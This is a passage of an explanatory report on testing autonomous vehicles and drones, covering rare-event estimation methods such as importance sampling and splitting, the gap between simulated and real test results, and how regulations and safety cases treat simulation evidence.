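A bad proposal can give a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the drone also crashes in gusts from the other side, below −4.75. The true failure probability is now about 2.0 in a million. The testers' proposal is centred on 4.75 and produces a gust below −4.75 about once in 10²¹ draws. They will see crashes on only one side, and after 540 runs they will report 1.0 in a million with an apparent error of 10%. If a gust below −4.75 did occur, its weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴ would dominate the estimate.

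*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when failures have become more frequent in the sample. The paper applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, such as harmful text. The nominal distribution is easier to obtain for a language model than for wind or traffic, because the model assigns a probability to every possible output for a fixed prompt.

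One precaution is to draw some of the runs from the nominal distribution. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw a fixed share ε of the runs this way and the rest from situations in which a model predicts failures. The model was trained on a stand-in for the system under test, so its predictions can be poor for a system that works differently. Because of the nominal runs, the sampler will still eventually reach every possible failure, and no weight can exceed 1/ε.

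With ε at 10%, the drone's testers would still need about ten million runs on average to see the first crash from the neglected side. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses a related need with an estimator whose accuracy guarantees hold for a finite number of runs.

### When the nominal distribution is wrong

The estimate from the 540 runs applies to gusts with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, the drone crashes about 38 times in a million, or 37 times as often as the testers estimated. More runs would only bring the estimate closer to 1.0 in a million, because it would still be based on the gusts that the testers specified.

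Small errors in the distribution matter so much because the failure lies far out in its tail. If the true standard deviation is 1% larger than the testers assumed, the crash probability rises by about a quarter. To estimate that probability to within 10%, they would need to know the standard deviation to within about 0.4%, which takes nearly 28,000 independent gust measurements. The strongest gust in a sample of that size would typically be about 4, so the testers would have no measurements from the region where the drone crashes and would have to assume that gusts there still follow the normal curve.

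It may not. If one gust in 10,000 comes from a thunderstorm, and storm gusts have three times the usual spread, the crash probability is nearly 7 in a million. A sample of 28,000 gusts would contain only about three from storms, and most of those would be of ordinary strength.

Testers can check how sensitive their estimate is to the nominal distribution without running the simulator again, by recalculating the weights of the same runs with a different distribution. In this example, the original 540 runs would give the figure of 38 in a million to within about 8%. The testers could then report the crash probability for a range of plausible wind distributions, which is more honest than reporting a single number, though they could not tell from the runs which distribution is the real one. An adversary's behavior has no fixed distribution to put in the formula, so testers can at most estimate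 the probability of failure given a particular attack.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids having to choose a proposal. It treats a rare failure as a series of steps, each fairly common once the previous one has happened, and multiplies their probabilities. Corso and colleagues describe a version that sets the steps as it goes:

1. Run the simulator N times with disturbances from the nominal distribution, and score how close each run came to failure.
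2. Keep the closest tenth, and make copies until there are N runs again.
3. Change each copy at random, under rules that keep it at least as close to failure as the threshold and preserve the nominal probabilities.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure itself, then multiply the fractions.

For gusts from one side, the thresholds would settle near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each of the six steps has a probability of one in ten, so together they give a probability of one in a million. In the best case, estimating this with a 10% error takes 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total. The actual number is higher because the altered copies still resemble the runs they came from.

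*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also uses splitting, for failures in communication networks. Structural and mechanical engineers call the method subset simulation, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines it with importance sampling. Like a falsification search, splitting needs a score that falls gradually as a failure approaches.

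The cross-entropy method is a form of importance sampling in which the computer improves the proposal. The testers choose a family of distributions, such as normal curves with different centres. The computer draws a batch of disturbances, keeps those closest to failure, weights them, and moves the curve to fit them. It then repeats these steps from the new curve. In the gust example, if it keeps the tenth closest to failure each time, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.75, then 3.3, 4.8 and 4.95, where it stops.

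Corso and colleagues list uses of this method for aircraft collision avoidance and for driving. A single bell-shaped curve cannot fit failures on both sides, so the method can produce the under-coverage described above without warning. Another approach in their survey learns where failures lie from earlier, weaker versions of the same system, which fail more frequently and often in related ways.

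### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

A single number can describe a gust, but a drive through traffic involves thousands of choices by other drivers. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those choices, which can easily become extremely large or small. If the testers made each of 100 manoeuvres twice as likely as normal, a run containing them all would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰.

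*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023), introduced a solution that led to several later results. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles nearly always drive as people do in recorded traffic, so their ratios are 1. Only selected vehicles at selected moments make a dangerous move more often than normal. The group's earlier work used hand-written rules to pick those moments, but in the 2023 paper a neural network learned when to act.

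Standard reinforcement learning failed at such tasks because hardly any moments in ordinary driving affect whether there is a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is what they mean by "dense". This removed 99.3% of the time steps when they trained a network simply to cause crashes. They trained the network that chose moments for the probability estimate to make the estimate vary as little as possible, so its reward penalised crashes with large weights.

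In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed 1.58 times per ten million runs in normal traffic and about 3 times per thousand in the trained traffic, roughly 20,000 times as often. The weighted estimates of the rate of each type of crash agreed with the rates from normal traffic, within the precision of the experiment. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million by plain Monte Carlo.

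That is 2,100 times fewer runs, although crashes had become 20,000 times more common. The number of runs fell by a smaller factor because the weights are uneven, so more crashes are needed for the same precision. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 30 crashes, while the trained traffic needed nearly 300.

They also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway test track and an urban one in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which passed their positions to the car. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. The claimed speed-up is about 100,000 times, because normal virtual traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, although nobody ran those tests to check.

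Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as estimates from the simulated normal traffic. They also argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from recorded driving. The mathematics supports only the first claim. An error in how often the simulated drivers cut in would carry through to the result, as the wrong wind did for the drone. The model also did not include weather.

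### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several of the same researchers have since built a full test programme on this method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent body give each vehicle two tests. One resembles a driving test with set scenarios. The other puts the vehicle in simulated traffic of the kind described above and estimates its crash rate.

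The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. The software had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles in a simulated urban test site, about 1,000 times the human rate. It passed only 6 of the 14 set scenarios. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, for example, 79% of the 33 test cases ended in a collision. That percentage is not a crash probability, because the testers chose more of the difficult cases.

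Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model against police records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was similar to that in Ann Arbor. This is a much better check than most traffic models get, but the drivers in the records were reacting to one another, so the comparison cannot show whether the simulated drivers react realistically to an autonomous car that stops without warning in a roundabout, as one driven by Autoware.Universe did until its developers fixed the fault.

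Autoware.Universe also crashes too often to demonstrate the value of importance sampling. At about one crash every 330 miles, plain Monte Carlo would collect 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. Importance sampling is needed for a car as safe as a human driver, for which plain Monte Carlo would take 33 million miles to collect as many. The same study also tested a real Tesla and a real Lincoln, but ran too few tests to show more than that such tests are feasible.

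*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that fails much less often, the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand plain Monte Carlo runs took 26 hours and produced no collision. The zero-failure formula then gives 95% confidence only that the failure probability in this scenario is below about 0.15%.

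They then trained two search programs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but its collisions relied on less likely errors and nearly all followed one pattern. A diffusion model, which learned to generate dangerous errors by refining random noise, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Its collisions were more varied and much more likely. Four were physically unavoidable by the time the danger was clear, and the other five were the planner's fault.

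To turn either result into a failure probability, Warner and colleagues would have to weight each collision by how likely its sensor errors are. They had not measured those errors, so they used a normal distribution intended as an upper limit on the errors of an acceptable sensor. This is a sensible way to set a requirement, but it would tend to overstate the crash rate of a truck with better sensors.

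### Combining simulated and real runs

Real tests avoid the simulator's errors but are few, while simulated runs are plentiful and may all be slightly wrong. The control variate method combines the two. Testers run n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and another k scenarios in simulation only. The estimate is:

real average + β × (average of the k extra simulated runs − simulated average of the n shared scenarios).

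Suppose a taxi drives through 100 real scenes and stays 3.0 metres from the nearest road user on average. The simulated average is 3.4 metres for the same 100 scenes and 3.1 metres for 900 others. The simulator apparently overstates the distance by 0.4 metres, but this error appears in both simulated averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 0.3-metre difference suggests that the 100 real scenes were easier than usual. With β at 0.9, the estimate is 3.0 + 0.9 × (3.1 − 3.4), or 2.73 metres.

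The factor β depends on how closely the real and simulated results vary together. Parashar and colleagues, who adapted the method for finding failures, set it to k/(k + n) times the covariance of the two results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. If the simulated results are uncorrelated with the real ones, β is zero and the estimate is just the average of the real results.

*Sim2Val* (2025) tested the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. It estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 scenes with both real and simulated results and 781 with only simulated results. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes. This was a favourable case, because the correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimate could not have been more precise than one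 from 919 real scenes, the total number of scenes used.

Distances are much easier to estimate this way than crash probabilities. If none of the n real runs ends in a crash, the covariance is zero, so β and the estimated crash probability are also zero, however many crashes the simulator produced. Testers can use near misses instead, but then they have to know how often a near miss becomes a crash. Parashar and colleagues point out that these methods usually rely on plain random samples, which seldom contain rare failures.

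### Errors that every run shares

The formulas for relative error assume that each run provides independent evidence. The runs are independent within the simulator, where one has no influence on the next, but their errors about the real taxi are linked because they all use the same models. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, every rainy run will make the taxi seem too safe, and a thousand more rainy runs will have the same error.

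Suppose the testers believe that modelling errors could make the simulated failure probability wrong by about 50%. This error and the sampling error are unrelated, so their squares add:

total relative error = √(0.5² + 1/(pN)).

The total relative error is 51% with 100 simulated failures and 50% with 10,000, so a hundred times as much computing reduces it by only one percentage point. Observing four real crashes would also give a relative error of 50%, so this simulator can never give a more accurate estimate than four real crashes would, even if it runs for years. The simulator's own 50% error has to be estimated by comparing the simulator with reality.

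Running the same tests in several simulators gives some idea of the modelling error if separate teams built the simulators. But simulators that share a tyre model or a set of traffic recordings can produce the same wrong results, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

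## How is the simulator checked, and when do its results count as evidence?

Engineers check a simulator by running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. The difference between the results is called the reality gap. It can cause false confidence, where the taxi passes in simulation but would fail on the road, or a false alarm, where engineers spend time on a fault that exists only in the simulator. False confidence is usually more serious because it lets a dangerous fault reach passengers.

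A single figure for agreement can hide both errors. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios both ways, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 970 | 10 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 10 |

The simulated and real results agree in 98% of scenarios, but the simulator misses half of the 20 real failures, and half of the failures it reports are false alarms. A simulator that passed every scenario would also match the real results 98% of the time. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of simulated passes that fail in reality the "false clearance risk". Here it is 10 out of 980, or about 1%. That figure also looks reassuring, so testers need the counts for all four combinations of simulated and real results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026)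 asks researchers to publish the full table of these counts and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark.

### Where the gap comes from

The same paper divides a road test into six components, any of which may be real or simulated. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Component | What it includes | How the simulation might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout, surface and weather | The road has no slope |
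| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Cyclists never wobble |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they provide | Headlights do not reflect off a wet road |
| Localisation | The taxi's estimate of its own position | The taxi always knows exactly where it is |
| Actuation | Steering, throttle, brakes and the car's motion | The brakes respond instantly |
| Control | The driving software and the computer that runs it | A faster computer reaches decisions sooner |

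*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving systems, reports that practitioners find lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. One practitioner also said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. A simulation that uses the original network is then testing slightly different software from what runs in the car.

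Many differences between the simulation and the road have no effect on the test result. At 50 km/h, the taxi covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the simulated brakes respond a tenth of a second too early, a stop with one metre to spare in simulation would be a collision on the road, but a stop with ten metres to spare would still be safe. Lambertenghi, Weissl and their co-authors describe this as a causal chain in which a discrepancy may change how the system behaves, and the changed behaviour may change the verdict. Researchers need evidence for both links.

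Their survey of the field suggests that such evidence is scarce. They selected 235 peer-reviewed studies from 4,195 publications, all of which measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it; 179 (76%) tried to reduce it. Nearly all the studies reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four families. These families cover how closely simulation matches reality in sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Nine studies used at least three families, including three that used all four.

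A study could use several kinds of measure without tracing a sensor error through to a changed verdict, and the survey could not establish how many studies did trace one. Another 89 of the studies involved no driving system, so they could not show any effect on one. The research therefore provides a good deal of evidence on how to make a simulated camera image more realistic, but much less on whether doing so would change a test result.

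The choice of measure also affects how good a simulator appears. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform that combines virtual and physical testing, and one of its measures is the correlation between the platform's results and real-world results. A correlation close to 1 means the two rise and fall together. But if the simulator always put the taxi 1.5 metres further from a pedestrian than it really was, the correlation would still be exactly 1, even though a simulated pass with 1.4 metres to spare would be a collision in reality. *VP-AutoTest* sensibly measures the size of the errors as well.

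### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check is to stage scenarios from the simulator with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a test site in Concord, California. They scanned part of the site to build a detailed copy in the simulator, and used a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving program. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues crossing.

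The researchers varied when the pedestrian started walking, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead had to be within 40 centimetres of the bumper for the test to count as unsafe. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests for the track and repeated each several times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

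| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 8 track runs of tests that failed in simulation, 5 were also unsafe (62.5%), including one collision with the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of tests that passed in simulation, 14 were also safe (93%), and the other was a near miss. These results support using simulation to decide what to test on a track. Setting up the scenario took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, so randomly chosen tests would have wasted most of that time. The unsafe runs also revealed faults in Apollo. In the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and in four of the other five unsafe runs it planned badly, switching between giving way and trying to go first.

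The 93% is weaker support for trusting simulated passes, because passes far outnumbered failures. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, there would be about 85 unsafe tests among them, compared with about 16 among the simulated failures. The true share is probably lower, since the team deliberately chose most of the passes it ran on the track from close to the failures. But even a share of 1% would mean the simulator had passed about 13 unsafe tests. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the share precisely, since, treated as independent random tests, they are consistent with anything from well below 1% to about 32%.

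The results also varied between runs of the same test. In one test, the car's closest approach to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. In the near miss, the distance was 1.94 metres on the track, compared with 5.85 in simulation. Some of the variation arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues then reran the simulation with the dummy's actual movements from four track runs. The simulated car's path still differed from the real car's by 5 to 11 on a scale that counts one metre or one second as 1. They concluded that the simulator could produce similar behaviour but was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

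The more recent *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested a small indoor car in four ways to find out which parts of the simulation caused the errors. The first two were full simulation and fully real driving. In the third, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. The fourth, mixed-reality testing, inserts virtual objects into real sensor data.

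They tested two driving programs. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was a modular program that located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path and then followed it. The table shows how many runs ended with the car crashing or leaving the track.

| Program and course | Fully real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
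|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular program, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm, and the other two show false confidence. Since one simulator produced both kinds of error, engineers could not correct for them by treating it as consistently too strict or too lenient. On an easier course, both programs passed every run in every kind of test, so a comparison limited to that course would have revealed neither kind of error.

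To find the cause, the researchers gave the modular program the exact positions of the obstacles. It then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so its earlier failures had come from perception. The simulator also had large actuation errors. At the same throttle settings, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Using the real car almost eliminated those errors, but the camera network's false alarm persisted while its images were simulated.

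Mixed reality reproduced the real failure counts in all three rows. It is a promising compromise because it also lets the car hit a virtual obstacle without damage. But the tests were only a few indoor runs with a toy-sized car, so they do not show that mixed reality would work as well for a taxi in traffic.

### When the real test is wrong too

Matched tests can mislead if the physical test does not reproduce the intended conditions. Some test sites make rain with sprinklers, and engineers usually describe its intensity by the machine's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two such sites. A setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31 at CARISSMA, an outdoor facility, and a setting of 175 produced about 139 at the PAVIN platform.

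Suppose engineers at CARISSMA test a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) under sprinklers set to 50 and compare the results with a simulated 50-millimetre storm. The sprinklers produce much lighter rain than the simulated storm, so a correct simulator will seem to exaggerate the effect of rain. If the engineers then "corrected" it, it would underestimate the effect of real storms.

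Artificial rain can differ from natural rain in the size and spread of its drops as well as in the amount of water. In one earlier experiment, the number of lidar points returned from a target fell as the artificial rain got heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The researchers attributed this to a change in the nozzles, which altered the drops' size and spread. Xia and colleagues therefore compare the drops along the sensor's path with those in natural rain. They describe one path in their own test area as equivalent to rain of 11.54 millimetres an hour, with an uncertainty of 0.31, and separately score how realistic its drops are.

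Whether a trial passes can also depend on what testers measure and when. Zhan and colleagues tested AI agents that control smart-home devices, using a simulator and a camera pointed at real lamps. In the simulator, all 240 trials of switching a light on or off passed. The camera showed 42 in which the light had not yet changed when the test checked it, a fraction of a second after the command. Once the lights had time to settle, all 240 passed.

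Such a delay hardly matters for a lamp but could matter for a brake, so a requirement that "the taxi stops when told to" needs a time limit. Testers also have to check the car's motion as well as its software's report that it has stopped. Zhan and colleagues also checked at the start of each session that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. When sunlight or darkness prevented this, they recorded no verdict, so they did not count missing evidence as agreement.

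### When simulators agree with each other

Engineers may check one simulator against a second, which costs much less than a test track. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), one lane-keeping program drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one simulator and left the lane in the other two.

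They also built a search program that runs each scenario in two simulators at once and favours scenarios that fail in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, which they define as not depending on a particular simulator. The figure was 47% for searches in a single simulator and 65% for the combined results of two separate searches.

Giving priority to failures that appear in both simulators should reduce false alarms caused by the quirks of one. It does less to prevent false confidence, and may increase it, because a failure that appears in only one simulator could be real. For example, if only one simulator represents wet tyres correctly, the search would give low priority to failures a driver would encounter in the rain. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure seen in all three simulators is a true defect, but they did not check this with a physical car.

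The smart-home study shows how two simulators can share an error. Its two simulators gave the same result on every trial that both could evaluate. Yet in 21 of 120 trials that the second simulator passed, the camera showed that the light had not yet changed. Requiring trials to pass in both simulators lowered the share of failures slightly, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to evaluate the shortest delays, so the requirement excluded those trials without detecting anything wrong in them.

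### The right answer for the wrong reason

A driving program could pass a test both in simulation and on a track but rely on different parts of the scene in each. For example, a network might choose the same steering angle using lane markings in real images and an oddly drawn skyline in simulated ones. Changing the skyline could then make the angles differ. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, therefore argue that validation should compare the evidence behind a decision as well as the decision.

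To find that evidence, they start with a matching pair of real and synthetic images and a network that they do not retrain. For each image, a computer looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most form a map of the evidence. The computer averages each map over the squares of a coarse grid, then compares the two:

distance = average over all squares of (value in the real map − value in the synthetic map)².

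In an invented example with only two squares, the real map has 0.8 for the lane markings and 0.1 for the sky, and the synthetic map has 0.2 and 0.7. The distance is (0.6² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.36, even if the steering angle is the same in both. A second version groups the pixels by the type of object they show, such as road or sky, to help engineers find the cause of a difference.

Safaei and colleagues tested ten image generators on three networks, which estimated a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Neither realistic-looking images nor matching outputs reliably indicated that a network was using the same evidence, as the correlations were weak and inconsistent at best. The method also detected a shortcut that the researchers had planted and that the outputs did not reveal.

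This is a good reason to add the check when engineers want to apply a simulator's results to scenes they have not compared with reality. It is less clear that a simulator must pass it. The experiments used matched images, not closed-loop driving, so they do not show that a smaller distance leads to more accurate verdicts on a track. The map also only approximates what the network relies on. Using the distance to adjust the image generators showed no advantage on this set of images.

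### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers build a conventional simulator from three-dimensional models and equations. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a car's sensors will show next, given what the car does. In a closed-loop test, it generates new sensor data after each of the car's actions. Engineers don't have to model each building or raindrop by hand, but the network may learn to produce scenes that look realistic but behave incorrectly.

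The driverless-taxi company Waymo announced its Waymo World Model in February 2026. The model is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and matching lidar data. Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, changing the layout of the road and its users, or changing how the car drives. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road, which its cars are unlikely to have recorded. The announcement gave no benchmark results or independent evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how often a pass or failure in these scenes would match the result on a real road.

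Comparing generated scenes with recordings is a natural first test, but according to the 2026 mapping study, a match does not establish accuracy once the car leaves the recorded path. If the taxi swerves around a parked van, the world model has to generate the far side of the van, which no camera recorded, and the reaction of a cyclist behind it. The study suggests checking new viewpoints, other road users' reactions, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors, using data kept separate from the training data.

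Engineers could check parts of a scene that has never happened, even though they can't run a matched test of the whole scene. They could train a version of the world model without any recordings of snow, have it generate snowy streets, and compare how the taxi behaves there with how it behaves in the withheld recordings. A close match would show that the model can go beyond its training data in one respect, but not that it can do so for elephants. Engineers could also put a large grey dummy on a track to check the camera images and lidar data for an object of that size, but this wouldn't test how an elephant moves.

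These partial checks are more useful for confirming failures than for trusting passes. If the taxi drives into the generated elephant, engineers can examine its software and perhaps reproduce the fault with the dummy. If it stops, they still know little about what it would do in front of a real elephant. Zhan and colleagues mention a scheme by Oefinger and colleagues (2026) for grading world-model simulators. Its highest level requires evidence that a simulator's verdicts hold in the real world, but Oefinger and colleagues could not implement that level because they lacked the real-world data.

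### What the rules require

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 185 on automated driving and a companion global technical regulation. Reports conflict on whether they are in force. Under the 1958 treaty that governs UN Regulations, countries have six months after formal notification to object to a new one, so Regulation 185 cannot have come into force by early October 2026. Under the 1998 treaty, a global technical regulation enters an international register on the day of the vote, but applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 treaty.

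The UN's earlier guidelines on assessing automated vehicles, known as NATM, recommend that companies compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any reliance on simulation beyond the scenarios they compared. The second recommendation is harder to meet, because companies use simulation largely to go beyond what they can test physically.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also combines checks on the simulation with physical tests. Its virtual testing protocol allows idealised perception within a specified procedure, so the simulated car may be given the exact positions of other road users. That can be reasonable for testing how the car brakes or steers, but a good result would not rule out failures that occur only when the car relies on its own perception. In the indoor experiment, the modular program failed half of its runs on the harder course with its own perception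 and none when it had the exact positions.

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has three levels of qualification for simulators. Several levels make sense because an error matters much less when engineers use a simulator to choose track tests than when they use it to replace them. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs.

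US defence policy requires three separate judgements about a simulation. Verification establishes that the program correctly implements its developers' design, and validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a particular purpose. It does not automatically extend to other purposes, so a simulator accredited for a piloted fighter such as the F-35 would need a new decision before testers relied on it for an autonomous drone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems also requires realistic operational tests.

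The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems is inconsistent about how much simulation can do. It calls simulation a complement to live testing, but also says that it addresses "all operational conditions and edge cases". It estimates that there are billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. At one second per combination, a thousand computers would take about 12 days to run a billion and 32 years to run a trillion. Testers would also have to repeat many of the runs to account for chance.

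Simulation can cover many conditions that live tests cannot reach, but its results are less certain. More computers would produce those results sooner but would not add conditions that nobody had thought to model. The simulations would also be hardest to check for rare conditions, because few live tests exist to compare them with.

### Using simulation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one city. The company divides this into smaller claims, such as that the taxi handles cars cutting in, and gives evidence for each. If part of that evidence comes from simulation, the company also has to show that:

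- the simulated cut-ins represent those the taxi will meet in the city;
- the taxi met the safety requirement in them;
- the simulator is accurate enough for cut-ins of this kind;
- neither the taxi nor the simulator has changed in a way that affects the result.

Thousands of successful runs support only the second point. The first requires data on how often each kind of cut-in occurs in the city, and the third requires comparisons with physical tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that small errors in a model can greatly change the results, and that methods which add virtual inputs to real driving have the same problem as full simulation.

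The amount of comparison needed depends on how strong a claim the company wants to make. To have 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail on a track, it needs to repeat about 300 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track without a failure, according to the same zero-failure formula used for road miles. At the Concord team's pace, that would take 12 half-day sessions, plus the time to set up each new scenario. To show that fewer than one in a million would fail, the company would need about three million track runs. Simulation therefore doesn't make it easier to prove that failures are extremely rare, because it is just as hard to prove that the simulator's passes are reliable enough.

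A company can get more from each track run by measuring the simulator's errors and accepting a simulated pass only if its safety margin is larger than those errors. In the Concord experiment, the car came up to 3.9 metres closer to the dummy on the track than in simulation. With a limit of 2.5 metres, the simulated car would therefore have to stay at least 6.4 metres from the dummy to pass. None of the seven tests reached that distance, including the two that looked comfortably safe. This method still assumes that the errors are no larger in other scenarios, so the company has to choose its track tests with that in mind.

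The mapping study suggests leaving the verdict unresolved when a plausible error could change the result. The company can use the unresolved scenarios to choose its next physical tests. For example, the taxi might pass easily when cars cut in 30 metres ahead and fail clearly at 8 metres, while results between 12 and 15 metres remain unresolved. Ten track runs in that range would probably add more to the safety case than another million simulated runs.

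The company also has to record which comparisons support each claim, because updates can make a comparison out of date. If it replaces the taxi's camera, earlier track tests may still support the simulator's braking model but not its camera images. A retrained neural network is harder to deal with because it may be sensitive to a flaw in the simulated images that did not affect the previous version. The company could therefore need new track tests even though the simulator has not changed.

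## What can testing say about threats nobody has listed?

Engineers can compare a simulator with a test track only for scenarios that somebody has described. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, also requires developers to deal with unknown scenarios. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), these dangers come from incomplete requirements or the system's technical limits. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a grey car in fog.

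The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the vehicle behave dangerously. The examples here are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a van is parked at the kerb, and the taxi passes it safely | Area 2: a car cuts in on a wet road, and the taxi brakes too late |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody listed a man carrying a canoe, but the taxi gives way to him | Area 3: nobody listed a cable stretched across the road, and the taxi drives into it |

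Hodge and colleagues associate verification with area 2 and validation with area 3. In area 2, developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and change the vehicle until the remaining risk is acceptable. In area 3, they have to look for hazardous scenarios they don't know about, for instance through road trials and randomised simulation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, describes the procedure. Any hazardous scenario the developers find becomes a known one. They then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet hazardous scenarios that are still unknown, and modify it again if that likelihood is too high.

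Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, but the taxi is just as dangerous as before until engineers fix the fault or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) also points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A company could find a thousand obscure scenarios and still miss the one that would cause most of the deaths. The standard therefore calls for statistical evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. It doesn't specify how low, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

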